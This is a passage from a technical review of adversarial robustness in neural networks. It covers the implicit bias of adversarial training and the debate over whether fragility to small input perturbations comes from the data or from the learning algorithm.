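The reason is the same as in standard training, except that the perturbed examples replace the original ones. The constraint guarantees a robust radius above ε at every training point.

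### Euclidean perturbations and faster convergence

For Euclidean perturbations, the dual norm is also the Euclidean norm. The perturbation lowers every classifier's signed output per unit of weight length by ε, so the classifier with the largest margin stays the same. Adversarial training therefore approaches the same separator as standard training, and that separator is already the most robust one in this norm.

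Adversarial training can converge to the maximum-margin direction much faster than standard training. Li, Fang and colleagues prove that its error in direction after $T$ steps can be of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, compared with $1/\log T$ for standard training. The weights grow roughly like $\log t/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$ while their component perpendicular to the maximum-margin direction stays bounded, so a smaller gap between ε and γ makes that component smaller relative to the weights. The fast rate requires a gap of about $1/\sqrt T$, so one must know both the margin and the stopping time in advance to choose ε. For a fixed ε, the weights still grow only logarithmically.

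Adversarial training also shrinks the part of the starting weights that is orthogonal to the data, which standard training never changes. The worst perturbation points against the whole weight vector, including this orthogonal part, so the perturbed inputs have a component along it and the gradient step shrinks it. In the earlier 401-coordinate example, an orthogonal part that starts with length 1 is still 24% as long as the useful part after 10,000 steps of standard training. With adversarial training, using Euclidean perturbations of size 1 and the same step size, the figure is about 2%.

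In an experiment on MNIST 2s and 9s, Li, Fang and colleagues found that adversarial training also made networks with one hidden layer fit the clean training images faster. The advantage shrank as the networks became wider. The experiment compared loss and accuracy on those clean images, not robustness.

### Sup-norm perturbations and a compromise between norms

For sup-norm perturbations the dual norm is the l1 norm, which differs from the norm gradient descent keeps small. The limit is then a compromise. It has the direction of the solution to

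$$\min_w \|w\|_2+\lambda\|w\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot x_n\ge 1 \ \text{for every } n,$$

where λ grows with ε. As ε approaches γ, the solution approaches the separator with the largest sup-norm radius. Li, Fang and colleagues bound the error in direction by a multiple of $1/\log t$, so the guaranteed convergence is again slow.

In the two-point, 401-coordinate dataset, the first coordinate of $x$ is 1 and the other 400 are 0.1. The compromise that gradient descent reaches on this dataset gives coordinate $i$ a weight proportional to $x_i-\varepsilon$, or zero if $x_i<\varepsilon$.

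| Perturbation size in training | Weak weight ÷ strong weight | Sup-norm radius | Euclidean radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.122 | 2.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.141 | 2.14 |
| 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.267 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 or more, below 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adversarial training with attacks of size 0.05 hardly helps, because the weak coordinates still carry information after the attack. At size 0.1 the attacker can cancel them completely, and training removes them from the classifier. The resulting classifier has a sup-norm radius ten times the attack size used in training. It is the same classifier that coordinate descent finds under standard training, so it has the same trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy on noisy inputs.

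Training at a fixed perturbation size is therefore not the same as maximising the radius, even on this simple dataset. *MMA Training* (2018) relates adversarial training to maximising either a lower or an upper bound on the input margin.

### Homogeneous networks

Lyu and Zhu (2022), in *Implicit bias of adversarial training for deep neural networks*, extend the theory to homogeneous networks, as Lyu and Li did for standard training. The weights converge in direction to a KKT point of

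$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y_i N_\theta(x_i+\delta)\ge 1 \ \text{for every } i.$$

The result assumes that training follows gradient flow on the exponential loss and that the loss on perturbed inputs goes to zero. It also assumes that multiplying all weights by a positive constant doesn't change the perturbation, so the network's output at the perturbed input remains homogeneous in the weights.

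Several common attacks meet this last condition. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the signs of the input gradient. Its Euclidean counterpart divides the gradient by its length. Projected gradient descent repeats such normalised steps and projects the result back into the permitted region after each one. But these attacks do not always find the worst perturbation, so fitting the examples they produce may not guarantee a robust radius of ε.

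Lyu and Zhu prove that adversarial training of deep linear networks on separable data converges to the maximum-margin separator of the original data. This matches the result above for Euclidean perturbations on a plain linear classifier. With exact sup-norm perturbations, the solution of the optimization problem is instead the compromise between the Euclidean and l1 norms, because fully connected linear networks are still biased towards a small Euclidean norm at any depth.

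The new constraint excludes the fragile networks in Vardi and colleagues' theorem if ε is larger than the perturbation that fools them and the attack finds the worst perturbation. Their proof that every KKT point of standard training is fragile therefore doesn't apply to adversarial training. But the convergence theorem assumes that training reaches zero loss on perturbed inputs, so it doesn't prove that gradient descent will find a robust network.

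### When the optimizer and attack use different norms

Two classifiers can both be perfectly robust to perturbations of size ε on the training set but differ in robustness on new inputs. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues study this difference in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They measure it with the *robust generalization gap*, which is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on new data.

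The linear theorem extends to steepest descent in other norms. If the data are separable under attack, steepest descent with infinitely small steps minimises the norm that defines it, subject to the robustness constraint. Coordinate descent therefore minimises the l1 norm under sup-norm attacks and avoids the compromise. At the largest ε for which the data remain separable, every method maximises the same margin, so the choice of optimizer no longer matters.

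For a linear classifier, an attack lowers the signed output by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ at every input. Training makes the signed outputs on the training examples large enough to stay positive after this reduction, but those on new examples may be smaller. If $\|w\|_*$ is large relative to the signed outputs, many new examples will be misclassified under attack.

Their generalization bounds make this cost explicit. With $m$ training examples, $d$ input coordinates and labels from a robust linear classifier $w^\star$, the extra terms for sup-norm attacks are

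$$\frac{\varepsilon\|w^\star\|_1}{2\sqrt m} \ \text{ for l1 solutions} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|w^\star\|_2}{2\sqrt m} \ \text{ for Euclidean ones.}$$

If $w^\star$ has 512 coordinates, four equal to 1 and the rest 0, the second term is about 11 times the first. But when most coordinates of $w^\star$ are nonzero and each input has only a few nonzero coordinates, the full bounds give the Euclidean solution a better guarantee than coordinate descent, even under sup-norm attacks and despite coordinate descent's smaller l1 penalty.

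Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic data. They compared gradient descent on a linear classifier, coordinate descent on a linear classifier, and gradient descent on a diagonal network, which tends towards a small l1 norm. For each training set, they ran coordinate descent without perturbations to estimate the largest attainable sup-norm radius, then trained adversarially with perturbations smaller than that radius.

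When both the inputs and $w^\star$ used all coordinates, the methods generalized about equally well under standard training. Under adversarial training with few examples, ordinary gradient descent did worse, and the robust generalization gaps differed by more than 20 percentage points, which was more than the bounds suggested. When $w^\star$ used only about four coordinates, coordinate descent and the diagonal network did better even without an attack. Their advantage grew at a quarter of the maximum perturbation size and disappeared at larger sizes, as the theorem predicts.

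Gradient descent did better on the diagonal network than on the plain linear classifier, although both can represent the same functions. A mismatch between training and attack can therefore come from the architecture as well as from the optimizer.

The evidence from nonlinear networks is less clear. Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to tell MNIST 2s from 7s, using sup-norm perturbations of size 0.2. Both gradient descent and sign descent reached 100% robust training accuracy, but sign descent did better on new images by 4.11 percentage points, averaged over three seeds. The choice of optimizer made little difference under standard training.

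The linear account does not predict this ranking, because sign descent protects linear classifiers poorly against sup-norm attacks. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent did better instead, especially with fewer images or larger perturbations. These experiments show that the optimizer affects robust generalization in networks, but they do not identify a norm that explains which optimizer does better.

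Sign descent also avoided *robust overfitting* in the two-layer experiment, where robust test accuracy falls late in training while robust training accuracy keeps improving. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that an optimizer's implicit bias may contribute to robust overfitting as it takes effect late in training, but they did not test this explanation separately.

### Which features adversarial training learns

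Li and Li (2025) analyze one nonlinear network in more detail in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*. They chose nonlinear data and networks because standard training already makes linear classifiers robust to Euclidean attacks.

Each image is divided into patches. Each class has a robust feature, which appears strongly in a few patches, and a non-robust feature, which appears weakly in many. A sup-norm attacker can replace the non-robust feature in every patch with that of another class, but cannot erase the robust feature. A network can fit the training data using either feature alone.

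The network has one layer of convolutional filters and a smoothed ReLU activation that grows as the cube of its input near zero. Let $A$ be a filter's weight on the robust feature and $B$ its weight on the non-robust one. Early in standard training, they grow approximately as

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^2\sum_{\text{robust patches}}\alpha^3, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt}\propto B^2\sum_{\text{other patches}}\beta^3,$$

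where α and β are the strengths of the features in each patch. Li and Li assume that the second sum is much larger. The network then learns the non-robust feature first, and the loss becomes too small for the robust one to catch up. They prove that the network labels almost all new inputs correctly without an attack and almost none under attack. As on clustered data, the attack that fools it depends only on the data, so it can transfer between networks.

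The simulation used one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. If $A$ and $B$ start equal, the equations predict that $A$ only slightly more than doubles by the time $B$ diverges. In the actual network, $B$ doesn't diverge this way because the activation becomes linear at larger inputs.

The conclusion depends on how common and strong the features are. With two robust patches and 14 non-robust ones, the sums would be 16 and 14, and the same equations would favour the robust feature. Gradient descent in this model is biased towards the feature with the larger total signal, and that feature is non-robust only because of the assumed data.

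Adversarial training has two phases in Li and Li's analysis. Their attack takes one gradient step on the input and clips the step to the permitted size. At first, the network's weights are so small that the attack barely changes the input, and training again favours the non-robust feature. Once $B$ is large enough, the attack cancels that feature in every patch, so $B$ stops growing. The robust feature remains after the attack, so $A$ keeps growing and eventually dominates.

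The simulation used a perturbation size of 1.2, which is between the strengths of the two features. Under Li and Li's approximate update rule, a full-strength attack slows the robust feature's growth to $(1-1.2/2)^3$, or 6.4%, of its usual rate, but does not stop it. Robust accuracy stayed at zero until around epoch 150 and then began to rise.

The first phase depends on how the attack scales its perturbation. Here the perturbation grows with the network's weights until it reaches the clipping limit, so the attack does not meet Lyu and Zhu's condition on rescaling. A normalised attack could use its full budget from the first step and might prevent the non-robust feature from growing at all. Li and Li's theorem also covers only two-layer networks and one-step attacks.

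They looked for the same pattern in deep networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. To represent non-robust features, they made images that reproduced a standard network's internal representations. To represent robust features, they did the same with an adversarially trained network. During standard training, new networks became more accurate on the first set of images than on the second, and adversarial training reversed the order. This result is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence for its mechanism, because each set of images was made using a network trained by one of the two methods being compared.

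### A case where the standard loss rules out robustness

The analyses so far mostly concern data that both robust and fragile classifiers can fit. When the classes overlap, the most accurate classifier may be fragile, in which case minimising the standard loss better would not improve robustness.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves a result of this kind. A linear transformer combines information across its inputs with a simplified form of attention. Here it receives labelled examples of a new task and predicts the label of another input without changing its weights. The two classes are Gaussian, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. Each task rotates the data differently, and the attacker perturbs only the input to be classified.

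In unrotated coordinates and without an attack, the most accurate classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Under Euclidean attacks, the best weights are $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tau$ grows with the perturbation size. The first formula gives large weights to coordinates with low variance, even if their class means are close together, and the $\tau I$ term in the second limits those weights.

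For example, suppose the positive class has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 on one coordinate, and mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1 on another. The negative class has the opposite means.

| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under Euclidean attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without attack | 1 and 10 | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Best under attack | 1 and 0.2 | 84.6% | 69.5% |

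Kumano proves that if a sufficiently deep transformer minimises the adversarial loss, its robust accuracy approaches the best possible as the numbers of training tasks and examples per task grow. Transformers that minimise the standard loss stay below that accuracy even with unlimited data if μ has components in directions with at least two different variances. These theorems apply to minimisers of the losses regardless of which optimizer finds them.

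The gradient-flow result is much narrower. It covers two-layer transformers on data where the components of μ have at most two distinct variances. Training changes only the last-layer matrix that controls how the input to be classified interacts with the examples. Here, gradient flow on the adversarial loss reaches the best possible robust accuracy in the limit. The result does not cover deeper transformers with all weights trained.

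Kumano's experiments suggest the result may extend further. A ten-layer linear transformer trained adversarially with Adam came close to the best robust accuracy on synthetic data, while one trained with the standard loss did not. On two-class tasks from Caltech-256, six-layer transformers with ordinary attention had 62.4% robust accuracy after adversarial training and 23.8% after standard training. Their accuracy without an attack was 74.6% and 78.0%, respectively.

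### Was the standard objective at fault?

The success of adversarial training shows that gradient descent can find much more robust networks when the loss requires robustness, and that the standard loss does not require enough of it. The optimizer may still have contributed to the lack of robustness under standard training, because changing either the loss or the optimizer may be enough to fix it.

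In the 401-coordinate example, adversarial training at perturbation size 0.1 and coordinate descent on the standard loss lead to the same robust classifier. Min and Vidal made shallow networks much more robust by changing the activation function instead.

The cause of the fragility therefore depends on whether robust classifiers can minimize the standard loss as well as fragile ones can. In Kumano's setting they cannot, so the loss is the cause. On separable data, both kinds of classifier can bring the loss close to zero, so the fragility comes from both the loss, which allows either kind, and the training procedure, which finds the fragile one. Deep image networks usually fit their training images, so the separable case is more relevant to them, although new images from different classes may still overlap in the features those networks use.

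Adversarial training also specifies the norm and size of the changes that should not affect the label, which the standard loss does not, but it can still fail. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* shows that if the classifier and the attacker take turns finding their best response to each other, they may never converge, even when the classifier is linear and a unique robust equilibrium exists. In Shah and colleagues' planted-feature experiments, adversarial training failed at perturbation sizes that a classifier using all the features could have withstood.

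## Experiments that separate the data from the learning algorithm

Changing the labels or the loss can make gradient training produce a robust network, so the algorithm alone cannot explain non-robustness. According to a rival account, the algorithm plays almost no role. On this view, networks are non-robust because the data contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse, and any learner trained for accuracy will use them.

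The best-known case for this view comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels $y=\pm1$, a feature is *useful* if the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. It is *robustly useful* if the average of

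$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)$$

is still positive. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful.

Standard training favors features only for how well they predict the label, so it does not favor ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. This would explain why adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unperturbed images, since it discards patterns that help classify them. It would also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, since separately trained networks learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability doesn't stem from a particular class of model or training method, though they allow that it can have other causes.

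### What each account predicts

| Comparison | If fragile patterns in the data are the cause | If the selection made by gradient training is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same learner, data without the fragile patterns | Robust | Possibly still fragile |
| Same data, another learner with equal accuracy | Still fragile | Possibly robust |
| Two networks with the same data and learner | Perturbations transfer | Perturbations can transfer |

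If removing the fragile patterns makes a network robust, this is weak evidence against the selection account, because gradient training can select a fragile classifier only if the data allow one, and the removal may have ruled that out. The result is much more informative if the network stays fragile. In the second row, accuracy must be equal because a robust learner that is less accurate may just not use the useful fragile patterns.

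### Training on filtered images

Ilyas and colleagues tested the first comparison on CIFAR-10. They built a filtered training set in three steps:

1. Train a network adversarially, with Euclidean perturbations of size 0.5.
2. For each training image $x$, pick another training image at random and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until the last hidden layer of the adversarially trained network responds to it almost as it responds to $x$.
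3. Give the adjusted image the label of $x$.

The adjusted image should contain the features of $x$ that the adversarially trained network uses. All other features should keep their values from the randomly chosen image, which is unrelated to the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the adjusted images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the adversarially trained one.

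| Training | Accuracy without attack | Euclidean attack, 0.25 | Euclidean attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard, filtered through a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, filtered through an adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The control shows that rebuilding the images does not create robustness by itself. When Ilyas and colleagues started step 2 from random noise instead of a training image, robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.5 rose to 29.4%. They also ran projected gradient descent for up to 2,500 steps and tried another loss, but neither lowered accuracy by more than two points.

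If the result holds, changing only the data can make standard training produce a more robust network. But adversarial training, a different learning algorithm, determined which features the filtered images kept, so it still influences the new network through those images. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another, but point out that they changed only the training set. The selection account can explain the result equally well. On that account, the original images allowed both robust and fragile classifiers, and filtering removed some of the fragile ones.

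### Does the gain survive stronger attacks?

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tested networks trained on the filtered set that Ilyas and colleagues published. They used Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The table gives their results.

| Network | No attack | Gradient attack, 0.5 | AutoAttack, 0.25 | AutoAttack, 0.5 |
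|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer convolutional | 65.3% | 63.7% | 10.4% | 0.5% |
| AlexNet | 57.1% | 26.6% | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| VGG11 | 68.4% | 47.5% | 26.3% | 6.9% |
| ResNet20 | 72.4% | 35.7% | 7.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the apparent robustness at perturbation size 0.5 therefore came from a weak attack. No network trained on a sup-norm version of the filtered set kept more than 0.4% accuracy at 8/255.

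Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the failure of the gradient attack to overconfidence. The loss on correctly labelled images is so small that its gradient with respect to the pixels nearly vanishes, which leaves the attack without a useful direction. For the three-layer network trained on the sup-norm set, accuracy was 52.2% under an attack that followed the gradient of the usual loss, but less than 0.1% under the gradient-free attack.

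This experiment differs from the original, which used a ResNet50 with 85.4% accuracy. Tsilivis and colleagues trained smaller, less accurate networks for up to 2,000 epochs. They also chose the learning rate based on accuracy under a gradient attack, a criterion that could favour networks whose gradients vanish.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, came closer to the original result. Their ResNet50 trained on filtered images had 84.5% accuracy without an attack. It kept 42.2% under sup-norm perturbations of size 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while their adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They used 100 steps of projected gradient descent towards a chosen wrong label, which is a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Taking the two re-tests together, filtering probably gives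 some protection against very small perturbations and almost none at the sizes experimenters normally use.

Tsilivis and colleagues also tried to construct a robust training set directly. Their method fits a kernel machine, a classifier with an exact formula, to a set of images and attacks its predictions on other images. It then adjusts the pixels and labels of the first set to reduce the error under attack, and repeats. A convolutional network trained on the resulting MNIST images had 97.2% accuracy under a gradient attack of sup-norm size 0.3 but 0.0% under AutoAttack, where an adversarially trained network of the same design had 88.8%. The CIFAR-10 version failed in the same way at 8/255, although VGG11 trained on it had 31.4% accuracy against Euclidean perturbations of size 0.25.

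These failures weaken the claim that removing the fragile patterns from the data makes standard training robust, but they don't prove that no dataset would work. The search for better images used gradient attacks to measure success, so it could succeed by producing networks that defeat gradient attacks without being robust.

To explain the failure, Crawford and colleagues used their network trained on filtered images as the filter for another round. The new images looked much more like those from a standard network than those from an adversarially trained one, which suggests that standard training had again learned fragile features from the filtered images. They conclude that the features a network uses depend on both the dataset and how the network processes the input. This favours explaining adversarial non-robustness by the data and the learner acting together.

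### Fragility without fragile patterns

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but carry no information about the label. A standard attack moves the image towards a target class by lowering the loss $L(f,x,\text{target})$ of the attacked network $f$. Nakkiran added a second term,

$$L(f,x,\text{target})+\text{average over } i \text{ of } L(f_i,x,\text{true label}),$$

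where the $f_i$ are ten other networks trained on the same data from different random starts. The perturbation must therefore fool $f$ while the other ten still recognise the true class. With sup-norm perturbations of size 8/255, it fooled $f$ on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images, but it made a newly trained network choose the target class on only 0.8%. The standard attack fooled $f$ on 99.6% and transferred to a new network on 52.1%.

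He then checked whether either kind of perturbation contains real features of the target class. He perturbed every training image towards the next class in the list, relabelled it as that class, and trained a new network on these images. If the perturbations contain real features of the new class, the network should recognise ordinary images of that class. With standard perturbations, it labelled 23.7% of ordinary test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. With his own perturbations, it labelled only 2.5% correctly. It had learned to give each image the next class's label, as it would if the perturbations carried no usable information. Standard attacks therefore exploit predictive patterns, but the same networks also have weaknesses that predictive patterns don't explain.

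Nakkiran's second example removes fragile patterns from the data. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 plus noise of at most 0.1 per pixel, and one label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier can separate black from white under sup-norm perturbations of size 0.9. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one epoch. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of size 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image.

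Training made the network far more fragile than it needed to be to fit the wrong labels. A different classifier could go by colour except within sup-norm distance 0.05 of each wrongly labelled training image, where it would give the wrong label. The chance that two independent images of the same colour differ by less than 0.15 in all 3,072 pixel values is about $10^{-86}$, so this classifier would fit the whole training set and, on new images, withstand perturbations of size 0.1, ten times the size that fooled the network.

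In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept both constructions. They say they meant only that useful non-robust features are "at least partially" responsible for adversarial vulnerability, and that fixing other weaknesses will not remove those features. Wrong labels are probably rarer in standard image datasets than in Nakkiran's example, so the example shows that they can cause fragility, but not how much of the fragility on photographs they cause.

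### Why transfer does not decide between the accounts

Proponents of both explanations cite the transfer of adversarial perturbations between networks as evidence. If the data is the cause, perturbations transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns. The KKT theorems also predict transfer, because the perturbation they construct depends only on the training data or its distribution. Two networks trained by the same method on similar data share both possible causes, so transfer between them cannot show which one matters.

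The same problem affects a measure that Crawford and colleagues use to separate attacks that exploit features from those that exploit "bugs", which are flaws of one particular network. They run the original and attacked images through four networks trained identically from other random starts, then compare the shift in the average prediction with the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the attack shifts the average prediction about as much as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means that it causes almost no shift. At an attack size of 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks on a standard network scored below 0.1, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. Larger attacks therefore mostly exploit something that the networks share. But an attack that exploits a fragile averaged direction that gradient training always selects would also score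 near 1, so a high score does not show that the cause is in the data.

A better test would compare learning algorithms with different biases on the same data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this by using contrastive learning, masked image modelling and diffusion models, which learn from images without labels. Non-robust features that work well for ordinary classifiers were of little use to these methods, while robust features remained useful. This is evidence against the strongest form of the data explanation, in which any learning algorithm can use the non-robust features. The evidence is not decisive, because a method trained without labels is less likely to learn a faint pattern that predicts them.

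### When the data permit a robust classifier

Changing the learning algorithm can improve robustness only if some classifier is robust on the data. According to the most extreme explanation based on the data, no such classifier exists. If inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional space, almost all of them lie close to any boundary that splits the space into sizeable parts, so every classifier is fragile.

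Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, consider inputs in a ball of radius 1 that an attacker may move by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. They prove that if some classifier makes few errors under attack, then at least one class must be *concentrated*, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a region of very small volume.

The reason is geometric. To be safe from attack, an input must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies near its surface. For example, if a flat boundary cuts the unit ball in 3,072 dimensions in half, the points on one side that are more than 0.1 from the boundary fill only about 15 billionths of the ball. A class that withstands perturbations of size 0.1 must fit almost entirely into that fraction of the ball.

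Photographs are probably concentrated in a small part of the input space, since a random array of pixels almost never looks like one. Concentration is necessary for a robust classifier to exist but not sufficient, because two concentrated classes can still overlap. The separation between classes measured in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* is more direct evidence that robust classifiers exist. Adversarial training provides further evidence, since it produces reasonably robust networks on standard datasets. Ilyas and colleagues note that arguments from dimension alone cannot explain this result.

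### Changing the learner

In an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training on the same CIFAR-10 images raised accuracy against perturbations of Euclidean size 0.5 from 0% to 70.9%. This refutes the claim that the images make every good classifier equally fragile. However, accuracy without an attack fell by 4.4 points, as the data account predicts, so the data could still make accurate learners fragile. That claim fails on clustered data, where nearest neighbour and networks with polynomial ReLU units are both accurate and robust.

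Kernel methods make it possible to remove the training process while keeping a close relative of a network. An infinitely wide network, trained with very small steps on the squared loss, computes the same predictions as a kernel machine with the *neural tangent kernel*. This kernel, Θ, measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the network's output gradients with respect to its weights. The fully trained prediction is

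$$f(x)=\Theta(x,X)^{\top}\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y,$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs and $Y$ their labels. Solving a system of linear equations gives the answer without a single gradient step.

The resulting kernel machine is as fragile as a neural network. Tsilivis and colleagues report that such a classifier has 98.5% accuracy on MNIST without an attack and 0.07% under sup-norm perturbations of size 0.3. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) uses the formula to compute perturbations from the training data and architecture alone. On CIFAR-10 cars and planes, these perturbations lowered the accuracy of wide two-layer networks about as much as attacks that used the networks' weights, and eventually to 0%.

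Fragility therefore does not require gradient steps. But the kernel machine is a weak test of the selection account, because it makes the same selection. Among the functions that the kernel can express and that fit the data, the formula returns the one with the smallest norm, and gradient flow converges to the same function when the network's output starts at zero. A convincing test would need a learner that replaces both the gradient steps and the preference for the smallest norm.

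Tsilivis and Kempe also split the prediction into a sum of features, one for each eigenvector of $\Theta(X,X)$. Training fits features with large eigenvalues first, just as it fits high-variance directions first in a linear model. These early features tended to be robust, while useful but fragile features mostly came later. The early features also looked similar across seven kernels from different architectures, which fits the data account. However, keeping only the robust features did not yield a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

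In experiments on finite networks, the kernel changed during training, and it changed differently under adversarial training, which put much more weight on its top 20 eigenvalues. A trained network's features therefore depend on the learning algorithm even when the images stay the same.

Crawford and colleagues tried a milder change, sharpness-aware minimization, the variant of gradient descent that Moon and colleagues studied. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the share of attacks at 3/255 that scored below 0.1 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but robust accuracy at that size rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%. They also measured how fragile the shared features were, using perturbations built from the gradients of the other four networks. The average Euclidean size needed to fool the network was 0.38 with or without sharpness-aware minimization, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. The optimizer apparently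 fixes flaws specific to one network but not the weakness that the networks share.

A more radical change is to stop training all layers together. Gradient training normally uses the error at the output to adjust every layer, a procedure called end-to-end backpropagation. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, instead train one layer at a time and then freeze it. Each layer minimises

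$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B}-\alpha\right|+\beta\,L_{\text{CE}},$$

where $d_F$ and $d_B$ are the total squared distances between the layer's responses to images of different classes and of the same class, α is a target ratio, and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, computed through a fixed random output layer.

On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, networks with three hidden layers trained this way were about as accurate as networks trained end to end, and their accuracy fell more slowly under attack. This is consistent with the selection account, since both kinds of network learned from the same data. But the objective changed along with the training procedure, so the comparison can't show that local training is responsible. The main comparison also uses only random noise and the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack. AutoAttack completely reversed the results on optimised datasets,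 so the robustness gain here remains uncertain without a test against a stronger attack.

### Three meanings of "cause"

People disagree partly because they mean different things when they call something the cause of fragility. They may mean that fragility never occurs without it, that it always produces fragility, or that changing it would reduce fragility.

Neither fragile patterns in the data nor the bias of the learning algorithm is necessary in general for a classifier to be fragile. Training on Nakkiran's black and white images produces a fragile network even though the images contain no fragile pattern. On Kumano's overlapping Gaussian classes, the standard loss favours a fragile classifier whichever algorithm minimises it.

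Neither the data nor the learning algorithm is sufficient by itself to make a network fragile. Photographs contain fragile predictive patterns, but adversarial training on them produces much more robust networks than standard training does. Gradient descent on a linear classifier finds the separator that is most robust to Euclidean perturbations, so its implicit bias does not always reduce robustness. Fragility in trained networks usually requires both data that permit a fragile classifier and a learning algorithm that selects one.

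If a cause is anything one could change, non-robustness has several causes, and their importance depends on the case. On clustered data, changing either the labels or the activation function is enough. On photographs, filtering the data has so far given little protection against strong attacks, and changing the optimizer has made networks only slightly more robust. Changing the loss through adversarial training has had by far the largest effect. This ranking covers only the interventions tried so far, and a better dataset or learner could change it.

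### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

Much of the remaining dispute is about what counts as a "feature". In the earlier example with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters, take the function $f(x)=x\cdot(S_+-S_-)$, where $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the sums of the centres in each class. It has the right sign at every centre, so it is useful, but its robust radius there is only 0.22. By Ilyas and colleagues' definition, $f$ is a non-robust feature for an attacker with a budget of 0.25. One can therefore attribute the network's fragility to the data, which contain this feature, or to training, which averaged the data's 20 robustly recognisable clusters into something fragile. No measurement could favour one description over the other, because both fit the same network.

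Nakkiran objects to this definition because, he argues, every distribution has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that agrees with it on all the data. If he is right, we learn nothing about a particular dataset from the fact that it has such features. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a distribution on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists but training with any standard loss produces a fragile one, an example that defenders of the selection account could cite as support.

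Other disagreements are factual. One is whether a learner can match the ordinary accuracy of standard training on photographs while being much more robust. If it can, that accuracy doesn't require the fragile patterns, and standard training uses them because of its own bias. If a robust learner would still be less accurate even with unlimited data and the best possible learning algorithm, then matching that accuracy requires some fragility. Another disagreement is whether learners with substantially different biases, tested with strong attacks, rely on the same fragile patterns. The experiments with label-free learning suggest that they may not, but most comparisons so far involve networks that share gradient training and differ only in architecture or random start.
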